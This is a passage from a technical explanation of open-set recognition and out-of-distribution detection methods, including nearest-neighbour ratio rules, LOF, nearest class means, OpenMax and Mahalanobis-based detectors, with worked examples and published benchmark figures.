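The ratio lies between 0 and 1. If it is at most a threshold t, x gets the label of u₁. If it is higher, x is unknown. With t = 0.7, three inputs give these results:

| Distance to nearest example | Distance to nearest example of another class | Ratio | Decision |
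| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | Accept |
| 30 | 36 | 0.83 | Reject |
| 10 | 100 | 0.10 | Accept |

The first two decisions look sensible, but the third may not be. If the nearer class is only 1 unit wide, the third input lies ten class widths outside it. OSNN still accepts this input with more confidence than the first because the other class is so far away.

OSNN narrowly rejects the fish at 40 on the body-shape index. The highest training haddock measures 16 and the highest cod 6, so the fish is 24 from the nearest haddock and 34 from the nearest cod, a ratio of 0.706. At 39, the ratio would be 23/33, or 0.697, and OSNN would call the fish a haddock.

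The ratio is also close to 1 halfway between two separate classes, so OSNN rejects some ambiguous inputs as well as novel ones. OSNN is less reliable where classes overlap, because the nearest examples of both classes are close by and the ratio depends on chance. If cod and haddock are equally common around some value of the index, the probability that OSNN accepts a fish there is about 2t/(1 + t), or 82% for t = 0.7.

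Mendes Júnior, de Souza and colleagues also tried a variant without a threshold. It accepts an input if its two nearest training examples have the same class and rejects it otherwise. This rule rejects only inputs near a border between classes. The two nearest examples to the fish at 40 are both haddock, as they would be for a fish at 4,000, so the accepted region is unbounded.

### The shape of the accepted region

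The threshold on the ratio does give a bounded region. Take one training point a at the origin and one point b of another class at distance D. OSNN accepts x as a member of a's class if ‖x‖ ≤ t‖x − b‖. Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives

(1 − t²)‖x‖² + 2t²⟨x, b⟩ ≤ t²D²

Dividing by 1 − t² and completing the square turns this into

‖x + t²b/(1 − t²)‖² ≤ (tD/(1 − t²))²

This is a ball of radius tD/(1 − t²). Its centre is shifted from a by t²D/(1 − t²), directly away from b. For t = 0.7, the radius is 1.37D, and the ball extends 0.41D from a towards b and 2.33D in the opposite direction.

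With more training points, an input near a must satisfy the condition for every example from the other classes, so the region around a is an intersection of such balls. The region for a class is the union of its members' regions. Both are bounded, which limits open space risk. At t = 1 the ball becomes a half-space, and OSNN becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier that never rejects an input.

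The radius depends on D and t but not on the width of a's class, which explains the third decision in the table. If the nearest cod moves from 10 units away to 100, the ball around a haddock grows tenfold, even though the haddock class has not changed. The class furthest from the others therefore has the largest balls, and adding another known class nearby would shrink them. OSNN is therefore most permissive when there are few known classes and they lie far apart.

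However, OSNN does not depend on the scale of the distances. Multiplying every measurement by 1,000 leaves all the ratios unchanged, and the same threshold can work in both crowded and sparse parts of the feature space.

### Tuning the threshold on pretend unknowns

The designer has no examples of truly unknown classes, so Mendes Júnior, de Souza and colleagues choose the threshold by treating some of the known classes as unknown. They store some examples from the remaining classes as the reference set and test on the other examples from those classes together with the pretend unknowns. They repeat the test with different thresholds, keep the most accurate one, and then put all the known classes back into the reference set.

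Holding out classes during tuning may make the chosen threshold stricter than intended. With fewer classes in the reference set, the nearest example of another class tends to be further away, so the ratios are lower. When the held-out classes return, ratios rise for familiar inputs too. The held-out classes, which stand in for unknowns, may also differ from the unknowns that turn up later. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) objects that the threshold is still set empirically, which is risky because there is no information about the unknown classes.

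A fixed threshold such as 0.7 would work poorly with many features. Suppose two classes have 1,000 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages lie 10 units apart. A plane halfway between them would separate the classes almost perfectly. But the squared distance between two examples averages 2,000 within a class and 2,100 across classes, so the typical ratio is about 0.98. A threshold of 0.7 would reject nearly every familiar input. Raising it to 0.98 keeps the accepted region bounded, but makes its radius almost 25 times D.

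### The OSNN experiments

Mendes Júnior, de Souza and colleagues tested the rule on six datasets: scenes, printed letters, signs from Australian Sign Language and three collections of object photographs. They treated 3 to 12 classes as known and the rest as unknown. The difficulty varied a great deal because the datasets differ in size. With 12 known classes, the 15-class scene dataset has only 3 unknown classes, while the 95-class sign-language dataset has 83.

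OSNN significantly outperformed the other methods, which included a separate one-class SVM for each class and a nearest-neighbour classifier with a threshold on the distance itself. The comparison with thresholded nearest neighbour is the most informative because the two rules differ mainly in what they compare with the threshold. According to *Collective decision for open set recognition*, thresholding the ratio seems better than thresholding the similarity score.

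One of the measures, normalised accuracy, is a weighted average of the accuracy on known inputs and the accuracy on unknown inputs, which prevents the larger group from dominating. Another is an open-set version of the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It averages over the known classes only, but when the system accepts an unknown input, the precision of the class it assigns falls.

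That F1 score can still overstate the performance of a system that never rejects an input. Feng and Pasquali (2024), in *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest*, tested an ordinary random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, on data in which about 65% of the test inputs were unknown. The forest labelled every known input correctly and rejected none of the unknown ones. Its precision was 0.35 and its recall was 1, so its micro-averaged F1 was 0.52.

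The OSNN experiments also used hand-designed features rather than learned ones. For the scene photographs, every detector received 1,000 numbers recording how strongly each of 1,000 typical local patterns appeared in the picture. A hand-designed method called SIFT described those patterns. The letters had 16 simple attributes. A neural network trained on the known classes arranges its features quite differently, so the 2017 ranking may not carry over to those features.

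### Stray training examples

OSNN bases each decision on two training examples, and *Collective decision for open set recognition* argues that this makes it vulnerable to outliers. Geng and colleagues repeat the criticism in their survey.

A single stray training example can make OSNN accept inputs it should reject, or reject inputs it should accept. Suppose one haddock in the training set is recorded as 40, either correctly or through a typing error. The upper limit for haddock then rises from 39 to 119, because OSNN draws a new ball around the stray point and the nearest cod is 34 units away. Now suppose someone labelled an ordinary haddock at 12.1 as a cod. A new haddock at 12.0 whose nearest correctly labelled neighbour is at 11.9 then has a ratio of 1, so OSNN rejects it, however many other haddock surround it.

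Steyn, de Wet and colleagues (2022), in *A Nearest Neighbor Open-Set Classifier based on Excesses of Distance Ratios*, replace the two examples with two groups. Their method, KOSNN, picks a class by a vote among the K nearest training examples. It then divides the average distance to those examples by the average distance to the K nearest examples outside that class. With K = 3 and the stray haddock at 40, a fish at 100 has a ratio of about 0.81, because two of its three nearest haddock measure about 16. OSNN gives the same fish a ratio of 0.64 and accepts it.

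KOSNN also sets its threshold differently. It uses extreme-value statistics, which describe the tail of a distribution, to estimate how often a familiar input would have a ratio R as high as the observed r:

P(R > r) ≈ P(R > q) · (1 − (r − q)/τ)^(−1/γ)

Here q is a high value among the familiar ratios, and τ > 0 and γ < 0 describe the shape of the tail above it. If 10% of familiar ratios exceed q = 0.4, with τ = 0.4 and γ = −0.5, then the probability that a familiar ratio exceeds 0.6 is 0.1 × 0.5², or 0.025. A designer who tolerates 5% false alarms would reject an input with a ratio of 0.6.

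Such a threshold can correct the error on the class that is 1 unit wide. Familiar members of that class might have ratios around 0.001, so a ratio of 0.10 would be extreme. But the method fits one tail for all classes together, so a broader class with higher ratios can still make the threshold too lenient for the narrow one.

Feng and Pasquali change the distance measure by learning a weight for each feature. They train a random forest on the known classes, record how often each pair of training examples ends up in the same branch, and fit the weights so that weighted distances match these similarities. Features that help separate the known classes then count for more. Feng and Pasquali don't use the forest's similarities directly because all the points in an unbounded branch can have exactly the same similarity to the training data, much as distant points share a score in an isolation forest.

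They compared the methods on simulated data with two features, three known clusters and four unknown ones:

| Method | Accuracy on known inputs | Share of unknown inputs caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OSNN | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| OSNN with forest weights | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| KOSNN | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| KOSNN with forest weights | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Plain OSNN missed about half of the unknown inputs. The gain from the weights in the second row is convincing for this dataset because accuracy on known inputs stayed the same. Part of KOSNN's gain over OSNN may come from a stricter threshold, since it also rejected more familiar inputs. The weighted KOSNN also did better than the plain version on handwritten digits, irises and investment funds. However, learning the weights from known classes risks missing unknown ones, because a feature that doesn't help to tell cod from haddock gets a low weight even if it is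 the only one that would reveal a mackerel.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour

A rule based on absolute distance avoids OSNN's dependence on the gap between classes. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the distance from an input to its k-th nearest training example as the unfamiliarity score:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

where z is the input's penultimate feature vector, divided by its own length, and z_(k) is the k-th closest of the stored training vectors. The method ignores class labels. In the earlier table, where the nearest distances were 2, 30 and 10, a threshold of 5 with k = 1 accepts only the first input, so it rejects the one that lies ten class widths away.

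The threshold can again come from familiar data alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), which still uses this score, sets the threshold from the k-th neighbour distances of the reference examples. If the network was also trained on those examples, the threshold may be too low for new inputs.

Dividing each vector by its length matters because unfamiliar images tend to have short feature vectors. Two familiar vectors of length 10 that point 20 degrees apart are 3.5 units from each other. An unfamiliar vector of length 1 is only 1.4 units from a training vector of length 1 at right angles to it, so the unfamiliar input can look closer to the data if the training set contains some short vectors. After normalisation, the familiar pair is 0.35 units apart and the other pair is 1.41 units apart, so the unfamiliar input is correctly ranked as farther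 away. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from about 0.99 to 0.38.

Normalisation also removes the guarantee that the accepted region is bounded. A feature vector a million times longer than any in training still scores as familiar if it points in a familiar direction. The region is bounded only on the surface of the sphere where the normalised vectors lie.

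A large k-th neighbour distance indicates that training data are sparse around the input. If the features have m dimensions, the normalised vectors lie on a surface of m − 1 dimensions, and the density there is approximately

p(z) ≈ k / (n · c · r_k(z)^(m − 1))

where c is a constant. Sun and colleagues use this to prove that a threshold on r_k makes the same decisions as the best possible detector for the estimated density. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense region. Real unfamiliar images aren't spread out so evenly, and a new species that lands among the cod gets a low score.

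k determines how large a group of training examples must be to count as familiar. Suppose a training set of 1,000 fish photographs accidentally includes 30 nearly identical ones of mackerel. With k = 10, another such photograph has ten close neighbours and passes as familiar. With k = 50, its 50th neighbour must be some other fish, so its score is high. But k = 50 also raises the scores of a genuine class with only 30 examples, such as pollock, because the 50th neighbour of every pollock must belong to another species.

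Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The ImageNet value roughly equals the number of images per class. When they stored only 1% of the ImageNet vectors, the best k fell to 10, as the density formula predicts if k/n stays constant. Using the average distance to the k nearest neighbours instead of the k-th distance made little difference.

### The local outlier factor

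Absolute distance causes errors when some classes are much more tightly packed than others. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with a sparse cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100, and one outlier just outside the dense cluster. If neighbours in the sparse cluster are further apart than the outlier is from the dense one, any cut-off that flags the outlier also flags points in the sparse cluster.

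Their local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. The calculation has three steps. The first defines the reachability distance from a point p to a neighbour o:

reach(p, o) = max(d_k(o), ‖p − o‖)

where d_k(o) is the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour. Taking the maximum smooths out chance differences between points that are very close together. The local density of p is the inverse of its average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours N(p):

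dens(p) = 1 / mean of reach(p, o) over o in N(p)

The score is then the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of p:

LOF(p) = mean of dens(o) over o in N(p) / dens(p)

An LOF near 1 means p is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a higher value means it is more isolated than they are. Breunig and colleagues prove that LOF lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε for any point deep inside a cluster, where 1 + ε is the ratio of the largest to the smallest reachability distance in that cluster. LOF is therefore close to 1 for points deep inside an evenly spaced cluster, whether the cluster is dense or sparse.

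An example with one feature shows how the three rules differ. Suppose a dense class has training points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a sparse class has points at 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180. With k = 2, every training point is within 40 units of its second neighbour and has an LOF of at most 1.25. The thresholds below are 0.7 for the ratio, 40 for the distance and 1.5 for LOF.

| New input | OSNN ratio | Distance to second neighbour | LOF |
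| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 0.12, accept | 11, accept | 7.0, reject |
| 52 | 1.00, reject | 48, reject | 16.8, reject |
| 190 | 0.05, accept | 30, accept | 1.2, accept |
| 500 | 0.65, accept | 340, reject | 11.0, reject |

The inputs 14 and 190 are both 10 units beyond the edge of a class. That distance is large for the dense class but small for the sparse class, and only LOF accounts for this. The distance rule wrongly ranks 190 as more unfamiliar than 14. OSNN rejects only the input halfway between the classes and would accept everything from 180 up to 590.

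LOF's sensitivity to local density can also cause false alarms. If the training set contains many nearly identical photographs of one cod, the density around them is very high, and a slightly different photograph of the same fish may get a large LOF. If there are at least k exact duplicates, the density becomes infinite, which Breunig and colleagues suggest avoiding by counting only neighbours at distinct positions. A larger k reduces the problem but has the same drawback for small classes as before.

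LOF's extra step doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues compared LOF with the k-th neighbour distance on the same CIFAR-10 features. LOF had an average AUROC of 0.93 and an FPR95 of 0.40, while the k-th neighbour distance had 0.98 and 0.11. The network's training had pulled images of each class close together. If that left the classes about equally dense, LOF had few density differences to correct for and its density estimates mainly added noise, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

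### Memory and search

All these detectors have to store the training data, or at least its feature vectors. For ImageNet, 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers take about 10.5 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number. A simple search compares each new input with every stored vector.

In practice, the neighbour search can add little time. Sun and colleagues' network took about 7.0 milliseconds to classify an image, and searching all the stored vectors raised the total to 10.5. Searching a random 1% of the vectors brought the total back to 7.0 milliseconds and lowered the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.906. Random sampling is riskier if some classes are small, since a 1% sample may include no examples from a class of 30. For large collections, another option is approximate search, which finds probable neighbours without checking every vector.

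OSNN needs a slightly different search from the other two because it has to find the nearest example of another class. The thousand examples nearest to a typical haddock may all be haddock, so a standard query for a few neighbours can miss it. A separate index for each class solves this but requires one query per class. LOF needs the density around every stored example. A program can compute these densities once in advance, but adding training data changes some of them.

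Nearest-neighbour search takes much more computation when a system has to score each part of an image separately. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) does this for networks that label each region of an image as road, car, pavement and so on. Each location's score is the average distance from its feature vector to the k nearest vectors in a reference library. For a grid of 64 × 128 locations and a library of 100,000 vectors, an exact search computes about 819 million distances per image.

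## Nearest class means and Mahalanobis distance

Where a nearest-neighbour detector stores individual training vectors, the nearest class mean rule (NCM) stores one vector per class, the average of that class's training vectors. If class c has n_c training vectors z_i, its mean is

μ_c = (1/n_c) Σ_i z_i

*Knowledge is Never Enough* (2019) gives the usual classification rule, which picks the class whose mean is closest to the input's feature vector z. The distance to that mean can also serve as an unfamiliarity score:

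s(x) = min_c ‖z − μ_c‖

On the body-shape index, the mean is 0 for cod and 10 for haddock, and every training fish is within 6 of its species' mean. The fish at 40 is 30 away from the nearest mean, so a threshold of 7 rejects it. That threshold accepts only values between −7 and 17, so the accepted region is bounded.

### Two verdicts from the same means

NCM can also produce probabilities. The usual way, which Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, describe, is to apply softmax to the distances. With squared distances, the probability of class c is

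p_c = exp(−½‖z − μ_c‖²) / Σ_j exp(−½‖z − μ_j‖²)

Take two classes with means (0, 0) and (4, 0):

| Point | Distance to nearest mean | Top probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.9997 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.50 |
| (0, 20) | 20 | 0.9997 |
| (2, 20) | 20.1 | 0.50 |

The point (0, 20) gets exactly the same probability as the class mean itself. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities explains this:

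log(p_1 / p_2) = ½‖z − μ_2‖² − ½‖z − μ_1‖² = 8 − 4z_1

The second coordinate adds the same amount to both squared distances, so it cancels and leaves only the position relative to the border between the classes.

If each class has a standard deviation of 1 on both features, about 95% of its members lie within 2.45 of the mean. A distance threshold of 2.45 accepts (2, 0) and rejects (0, 20), while a threshold of 0.9 on the top probability rejects (2, 0) and accepts (0, 20). Both scores use the same two means, but the results differ because the softmax over distances measures ambiguity between the classes, while the distance measures novelty.

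Bendale and Boult warn against thresholding these probabilities because the nearest class has a probability near 1 at points far from the means. This is true in most directions but not along the border between classes, as the point (2, 20) shows. They also object that softmax assumes the list of classes is complete, and that every probability changes when someone adds a class.

### The nearest non-outlier rule

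Bendale and Boult's own method, the nearest non-outlier rule, adds rejection to NCM by thresholding the distance. Its score for class c is

f_c(x) = C · (1 − ‖Wᵀz − Wᵀμ_c‖ / τ)

where W is a matrix that rescales and combines the features, τ is a radius, and C is a positive constant. The score is positive inside a ball of radius τ around the mean. If it is zero or negative for every class, the input is unknown. With τ = 3 and features left as they are, the rule accepts (2, 0) and rejects (0, 20).

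Bendale and Boult choose the radius τ by treating some of the training classes as unknown and taking the value with the best F1 score, much as OSNN does for its ratio. In their tests, changing τ by 20% had only a small effect.

They tested the rule on ImageNet with hand-designed features. They learned W from 200 classes, added 300 more by computing their means, and then tested on those 500 classes and 500 unknown ones. The nearest non-outlier rule was almost 74% more accurate than plain NCM. Most of this gain may come from having a reject option, because plain NCM never rejects anything and so gets every unknown image wrong. In a smaller experiment comparing the two kinds of threshold, NCM with a threshold on the softmax probability performed about the same as NCM without one, and significantly worse than the nearest non-outlier rule.

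*Online Open World Recognition* (2016) notes that the method learns the matrix W offline from the initial classes, so a feature that matters only for later classes may get little weight. W also reduces the number of features, so it can hide differences just as PCA can. If W kept only the first coordinate in the example, the point (0, 20) would be at distance zero from a class mean. Bendale and Boult prove that the rule can limit open space risk in the reduced space, but add that any remaining risk, measured in the original space, may grow exponentially with the number of discarded dimensions.

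### OpenMax

A single radius for all classes works only if the classes have similar spreads. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that a neural network's outputs are too uneven for this, so they fit a separate model of distance to each class. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax step of a trained network and works on the logits:

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
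2. Measure how far each of these images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances.
3. For a new input, find the α classes with the highest logits and use the fitted curve F of each class to judge how extreme the input's distance d from that class's average is. F rises from 0 for an ordinary distance to 1 for an extreme one.
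4. Lower the logits of those classes according to F, and give the total amount removed to an extra class called "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the classes, including "unknown".

The class with the i-th highest logit v_i gets the new logit

v_i · (1 − ((α − i)/α) · F_i(d_i))

The algorithm printed in the paper uses 1 − F where this formula uses F, but 1 − F would penalise inputs close to the average, which contradicts the paper's description.

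Suppose a fish gets logits of 9 for cod, 3 for haddock and 0 for pollock. Ordinary softmax gives cod a probability of 0.997. If the fish is extremely far from all three averages and α = 3, OpenMax lowers the logits to 3, 2 and 0. It uses the total amount removed, 7, as the logit for "unknown", which then has a probability of 0.97. If the fish were at an ordinary distance from the cod average, the cod logit would stay at 9.

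OpenMax uses the whole vector of logits, which makes it harder to fool than a rule that uses only the largest logit. A photograph of a hammerhead shark normally also raises the logits of other sharks, whales and large fish. An image constructed only to produce a high hammerhead logit tends to leave these other logits at unusual values, so its logit vector lies far from the hammerhead average. On ImageNet, OpenMax correctly handled 3,450 more of 80,000 familiar, unknown and constructed test images than a threshold on softmax confidence did.

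A new species of shark also raises the logits of sharks and whales, so its vector may be close to a known average and the method may fail to detect it. Bendale and Boult therefore also reject inputs whose top probability is low. When they fitted each curve to more than 20 distances, the method rejected more unknown images but also too many familiar ones.

*MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) fits Weibull distributions directly to the logits, without class means or distances, and reports better results than OpenMax, so modelling the distance to a mean may not be the best use of the logits.

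### From Gaussian classes to Mahalanobis distance

Plain NCM treats a given distance the same in every direction, although familiar data usually vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the length and weight of cod, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.9. A fish 2 units above average on both is long and heavy, which is normal, but a fish 2 units above average in length and 2 below in weight is very odd. Both are at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the mean.

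Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For deviations a and b on two such features with correlation ρ, its square is

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

This gives 4.2 for the long, heavy fish and 80 for the long, light one.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, derive a detector from this distance. They assume that the penultimate features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix S that all classes share. S records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together:

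S = (1/n) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ

With D features, the log density of class c at the point z is

log p(z | c) = −½(z − μ_c)ᵀS⁻¹(z − μ_c) − ½ log det S − (D/2) log 2π

The last two terms are the same for every class and every input. The class with the highest density is therefore the one with the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance, and that distance is the unfamiliarity score:

M(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀS⁻¹(z − μ_c)

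If S is the identity matrix, this is the square of the plain NCM distance.

The same assumptions also lead to a softmax classifier. By Bayes' rule, if class c makes up a share β_c of the data, its probability given z is

P(c | z) = exp(w_cᵀz + b_c) / Σ_j exp(w_jᵀz + b_j)

with w_c = S⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c + log β_c. The term zᵀS⁻¹z, which grows with distance from the data, occurs in the density of every class and cancels, as the second coordinate did in the two-mean example. The distance score keeps that term.

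Lee and colleagues take this link as a reason to expect Gaussian features in ordinary softmax networks. The link doesn't guarantee them, because a softmax classifier can also work well on features that aren't Gaussian. As further evidence, they found that choosing the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's own softmax. That result suggests that the borders between classes are well placed, but a detector depends more on the shape of each class's outer edge.

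### What the 2018 results depended on

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. One changes the input slightly in the direction that lowers its distance, similar to ODIN's step. The other computes a distance at several layers of the network and combines them in a weighted sum. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the results were:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
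| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| ODIN | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis, altered input | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Mahalanobis, both refinements | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The basic distance beat MSP but not ODIN. Much of the final result comes from the refinements, which Lee and colleagues tuned on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they tested on. The objection to ODIN's tuning therefore applies here too.

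They also tuned the refinements without OOD data, using familiar images altered to mislead the classifier. They write that the method keeps its performance under such tuning, but their figures are mixed. On the pair in the table, the AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. For a similar network trained on CIFAR-100, again with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, it fell from 0.98 to 0.84. MSP scored 0.80 there, so the method kept only a much smaller advantage.

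### Relative Mahalanobis distance

House numbers look very different from the objects in CIFAR-10. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that the distance often fails when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. To find out why, they split it into separate contributions from the D directions along which the features vary independently:

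M = Σ_d l_d² / λ_d

where l_d is the input's deviation from the class mean along direction d and λ_d is the variance in that direction. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, images from CIFAR-10 deviated more than familiar ones only along the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions contributed about the same for both, but they made up a large part of the sum and their variation hid the difference.

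The proposed remedy is to subtract a second distance. M_0 is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without class labels, and the relative Mahalanobis distance is

R(x) = min_c M_c(x) − M_0(x)

The two Gaussians are nearly the same along a direction where all the class means coincide, so their contributions cancel. The single Gaussian is much wider along a direction that separates the classes, so it contributes little and most of the class distance remains.

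For example, suppose two equally common classes have 1,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The class means are −3 and 3 on the first feature and equal on all the others. An input with a value of 0 on the first feature and ordinary values elsewhere belongs to neither class. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages 1,008 for such inputs and 1,000 for familiar ones. Distances for familiar inputs have a standard deviation of about 45, so the AUROC is only about 0.55. The relative distance cancels the contribution of the other 999 features. Such inputs then score 9, while familiar inputs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the AUROC is almost 1.

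The gains on real data depended on the network:

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative | MSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100; CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100 | Trained from scratch | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Genomic sequences; other genomic sequences | Trained from scratch | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| User requests; requests of other kinds | Pretrained language model | 0.75 | 0.92 | – |
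| User requests; requests of other kinds | The same, fine-tuned | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100; CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned vision transformer | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The relative distance helped most on the pretrained language model, which had never learned to separate these requests. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning (further training on the familiar classes). Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that familiar and unfamiliar inputs share, so the relative distance has little left to cancel.

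The plain distance can also become less effective at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the classifier becomes more accurate. On the genomic sequences, its AUROC reached 0.66 early in training and then fell to 0.53, while classification accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

Subtracting M_0 has a cost, which the two-mean example makes visible. With equally common classes and a standard deviation of 1 on each feature, the single Gaussian has its mean at (2, 0) and variances of 5 and 1:

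| Point | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.8 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 20) | 400 | −0.8 |
| (−20, 0) | 400 | 303 |

The relative distance gives (0, 20) the same score as a class mean and ranks (2, 0) as more unfamiliar, just as the softmax over distances does. Unlike the softmax, it still flags (−20, 0), because that point is far out along the direction that separates the classes. But its accepted region is unbounded in every direction that doesn't separate the classes. A near-OOD image may differ from the training images mainly in features that separate the known classes, but the output of a broken sensor may differ mainly in other features.

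### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces another failure to differences in feature vector length. In several strong ImageNet networks, length varied much more, both between and within classes, than the Gaussian model predicts. Longer vectors got higher unfamiliarity scores whether or not the images were familiar, so unfamiliar images with short vectors were mistaken for familiar ones.

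A simplified case with two equally common classes and a few features shows how the shared covariance causes this. Suppose class A has a mean of length 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, while class B has a mean of length 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The shared covariance averages the two variances, 1 and 100, which gives a standard deviation of 7.1. An unfamiliar vector of length 1 at right angles to A's mean is 10.05 from that mean, or 1.4 shared standard deviations. Ordinary members of class B are often further than that from B's mean, so any threshold that flags the unfamiliar vector also flags many of them.

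Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. In the example, each class then has a standard deviation of about 0.1 perpendicular to its mean direction, so a single covariance fits both. The unfamiliar vector is now 1.41 from A's mean, or at least 14 standard deviations.

Across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, normalisation lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.425 to 0.349 and that of the relative distance from 0.418 to 0.389. Normalising the plain distance therefore worked better than subtracting a second distance. Networks with very uneven feature lengths improved the most. For one of these, SwinV2-B, the FPR95 fell from 0.42 to 0.27, and a measure of how far class variances deviate from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12.

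Normalisation didn't help three of the 44 networks. Two of them had been trained with a recipe that already gave even feature lengths, and for one of these the FPR95 rose from 0.26 to 0.28. These two exceptions support the explanation that normalisation helps by correcting uneven lengths. Müller and Hein also artificially changed the lengths of unfamiliar images' feature vectors. Without normalisation, stretching the vectors made the images easier to detect, and shrinking them made the images harder to detect.

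The method also fixed errors on simple synthetic images, such as noise or a single colour. The ordinary distance on SwinV2-B failed on ten of 17 sets of these images, with an FPR95 of at least 0.10 on each. Plain images produce weak responses in the network and therefore short vectors. After normalisation, the detector passed all 17 tests. However, as with Sun and colleagues' neighbour distance, normalisation leaves the accepted region unbounded.

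### Several clusters and unequal spreads

A single mean describes a class badly if its members form separate groups. Geng and colleagues plot handwritten digits in which the examples of a single digit, such as 1 or 5, form several clusters. An input in the empty gap between such groups can score as more familiar than the training data, as it can with a one-class SVM whose kernel is too wide. Mahalanobis distance doesn't solve this, because it treats the separate groups as one wide class.

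A trained network may merge the different groups within a class. Bendale and Boult argue that if a network recognises a shark from any angle, its logits should be similar for all views, so one mean may be enough. They still suggest that several means per class could improve the method, for instance because a baseball on a desk has different surroundings from one in flight. Using several means covers each class better but takes more storage, and it makes the method more like a nearest-neighbour detector.

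Classes that differ in spread cause errors even if each forms a single group and all vectors have the same length. If cod have a standard deviation of 1 and haddock of 5, and both are equally common, the shared standard deviation is 3.6. A fish 7 units from the cod mean is seven cod standard deviations away but only 1.9 shared ones, so the detector doesn't flag it. The detector also wrongly flags too many haddock. A separate covariance matrix for each class would fix this, but each matrix has D(D + 1)/2 distinct entries. With 1,024 features, that is more than 500,000 entries to estimate from the roughly 1,300 images in a typical ImageNet class.

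### Too few examples for the covariance

Even a shared matrix can be unreliable. If there are fewer training examples than features, some directions have an estimated variance of zero, and S has no inverse. With somewhat more examples, the inverse exists but exaggerates deviations in the directions where the sample happened to vary least.

Suppose the boat has 1,000 training photographs, 512 features and truly Gaussian classes. The average squared distance of the training photographs from their own class means is exactly 512, because S comes from the same photographs. For new familiar photographs it is about 1,050, so a threshold set on the training distances would flag nearly all of them. Setting the threshold on fresh familiar photographs corrects it but doesn't remove the noise from the ranking. PCA, or adding a small constant to every variance, makes the inverse more stable but the distance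 less sensitive in some directions.

Relative Mahalanobis distance has the same difficulty because it needs two covariance matrices. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that it becomes less effective in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate. The choice of covariance matrix can make a large difference. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that adjusting the covariance while keeping the same class means raised the average AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.69 to 0.80 in near-OOD tests with a small residual network.

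A single fitted distribution can work well when the features suit it. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection*, compared 12 detectors on image and text features from pretrained networks, without using class labels. Their own method had the best average rank. GMD, which appears to be the distance to one fitted Gaussian, came second, and the isolation forest came tenth.

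### Small memory and easy updates

Class means preserve less detail than the full set of training vectors but take much less storage. For ImageNet, 1,000 means of 2,048 numbers take about 8 megabytes and a shared covariance matrix adds about 17, while all the training vectors take roughly 10,500 megabytes. Scoring an input with NCM also requires computing only 1,000 distances.

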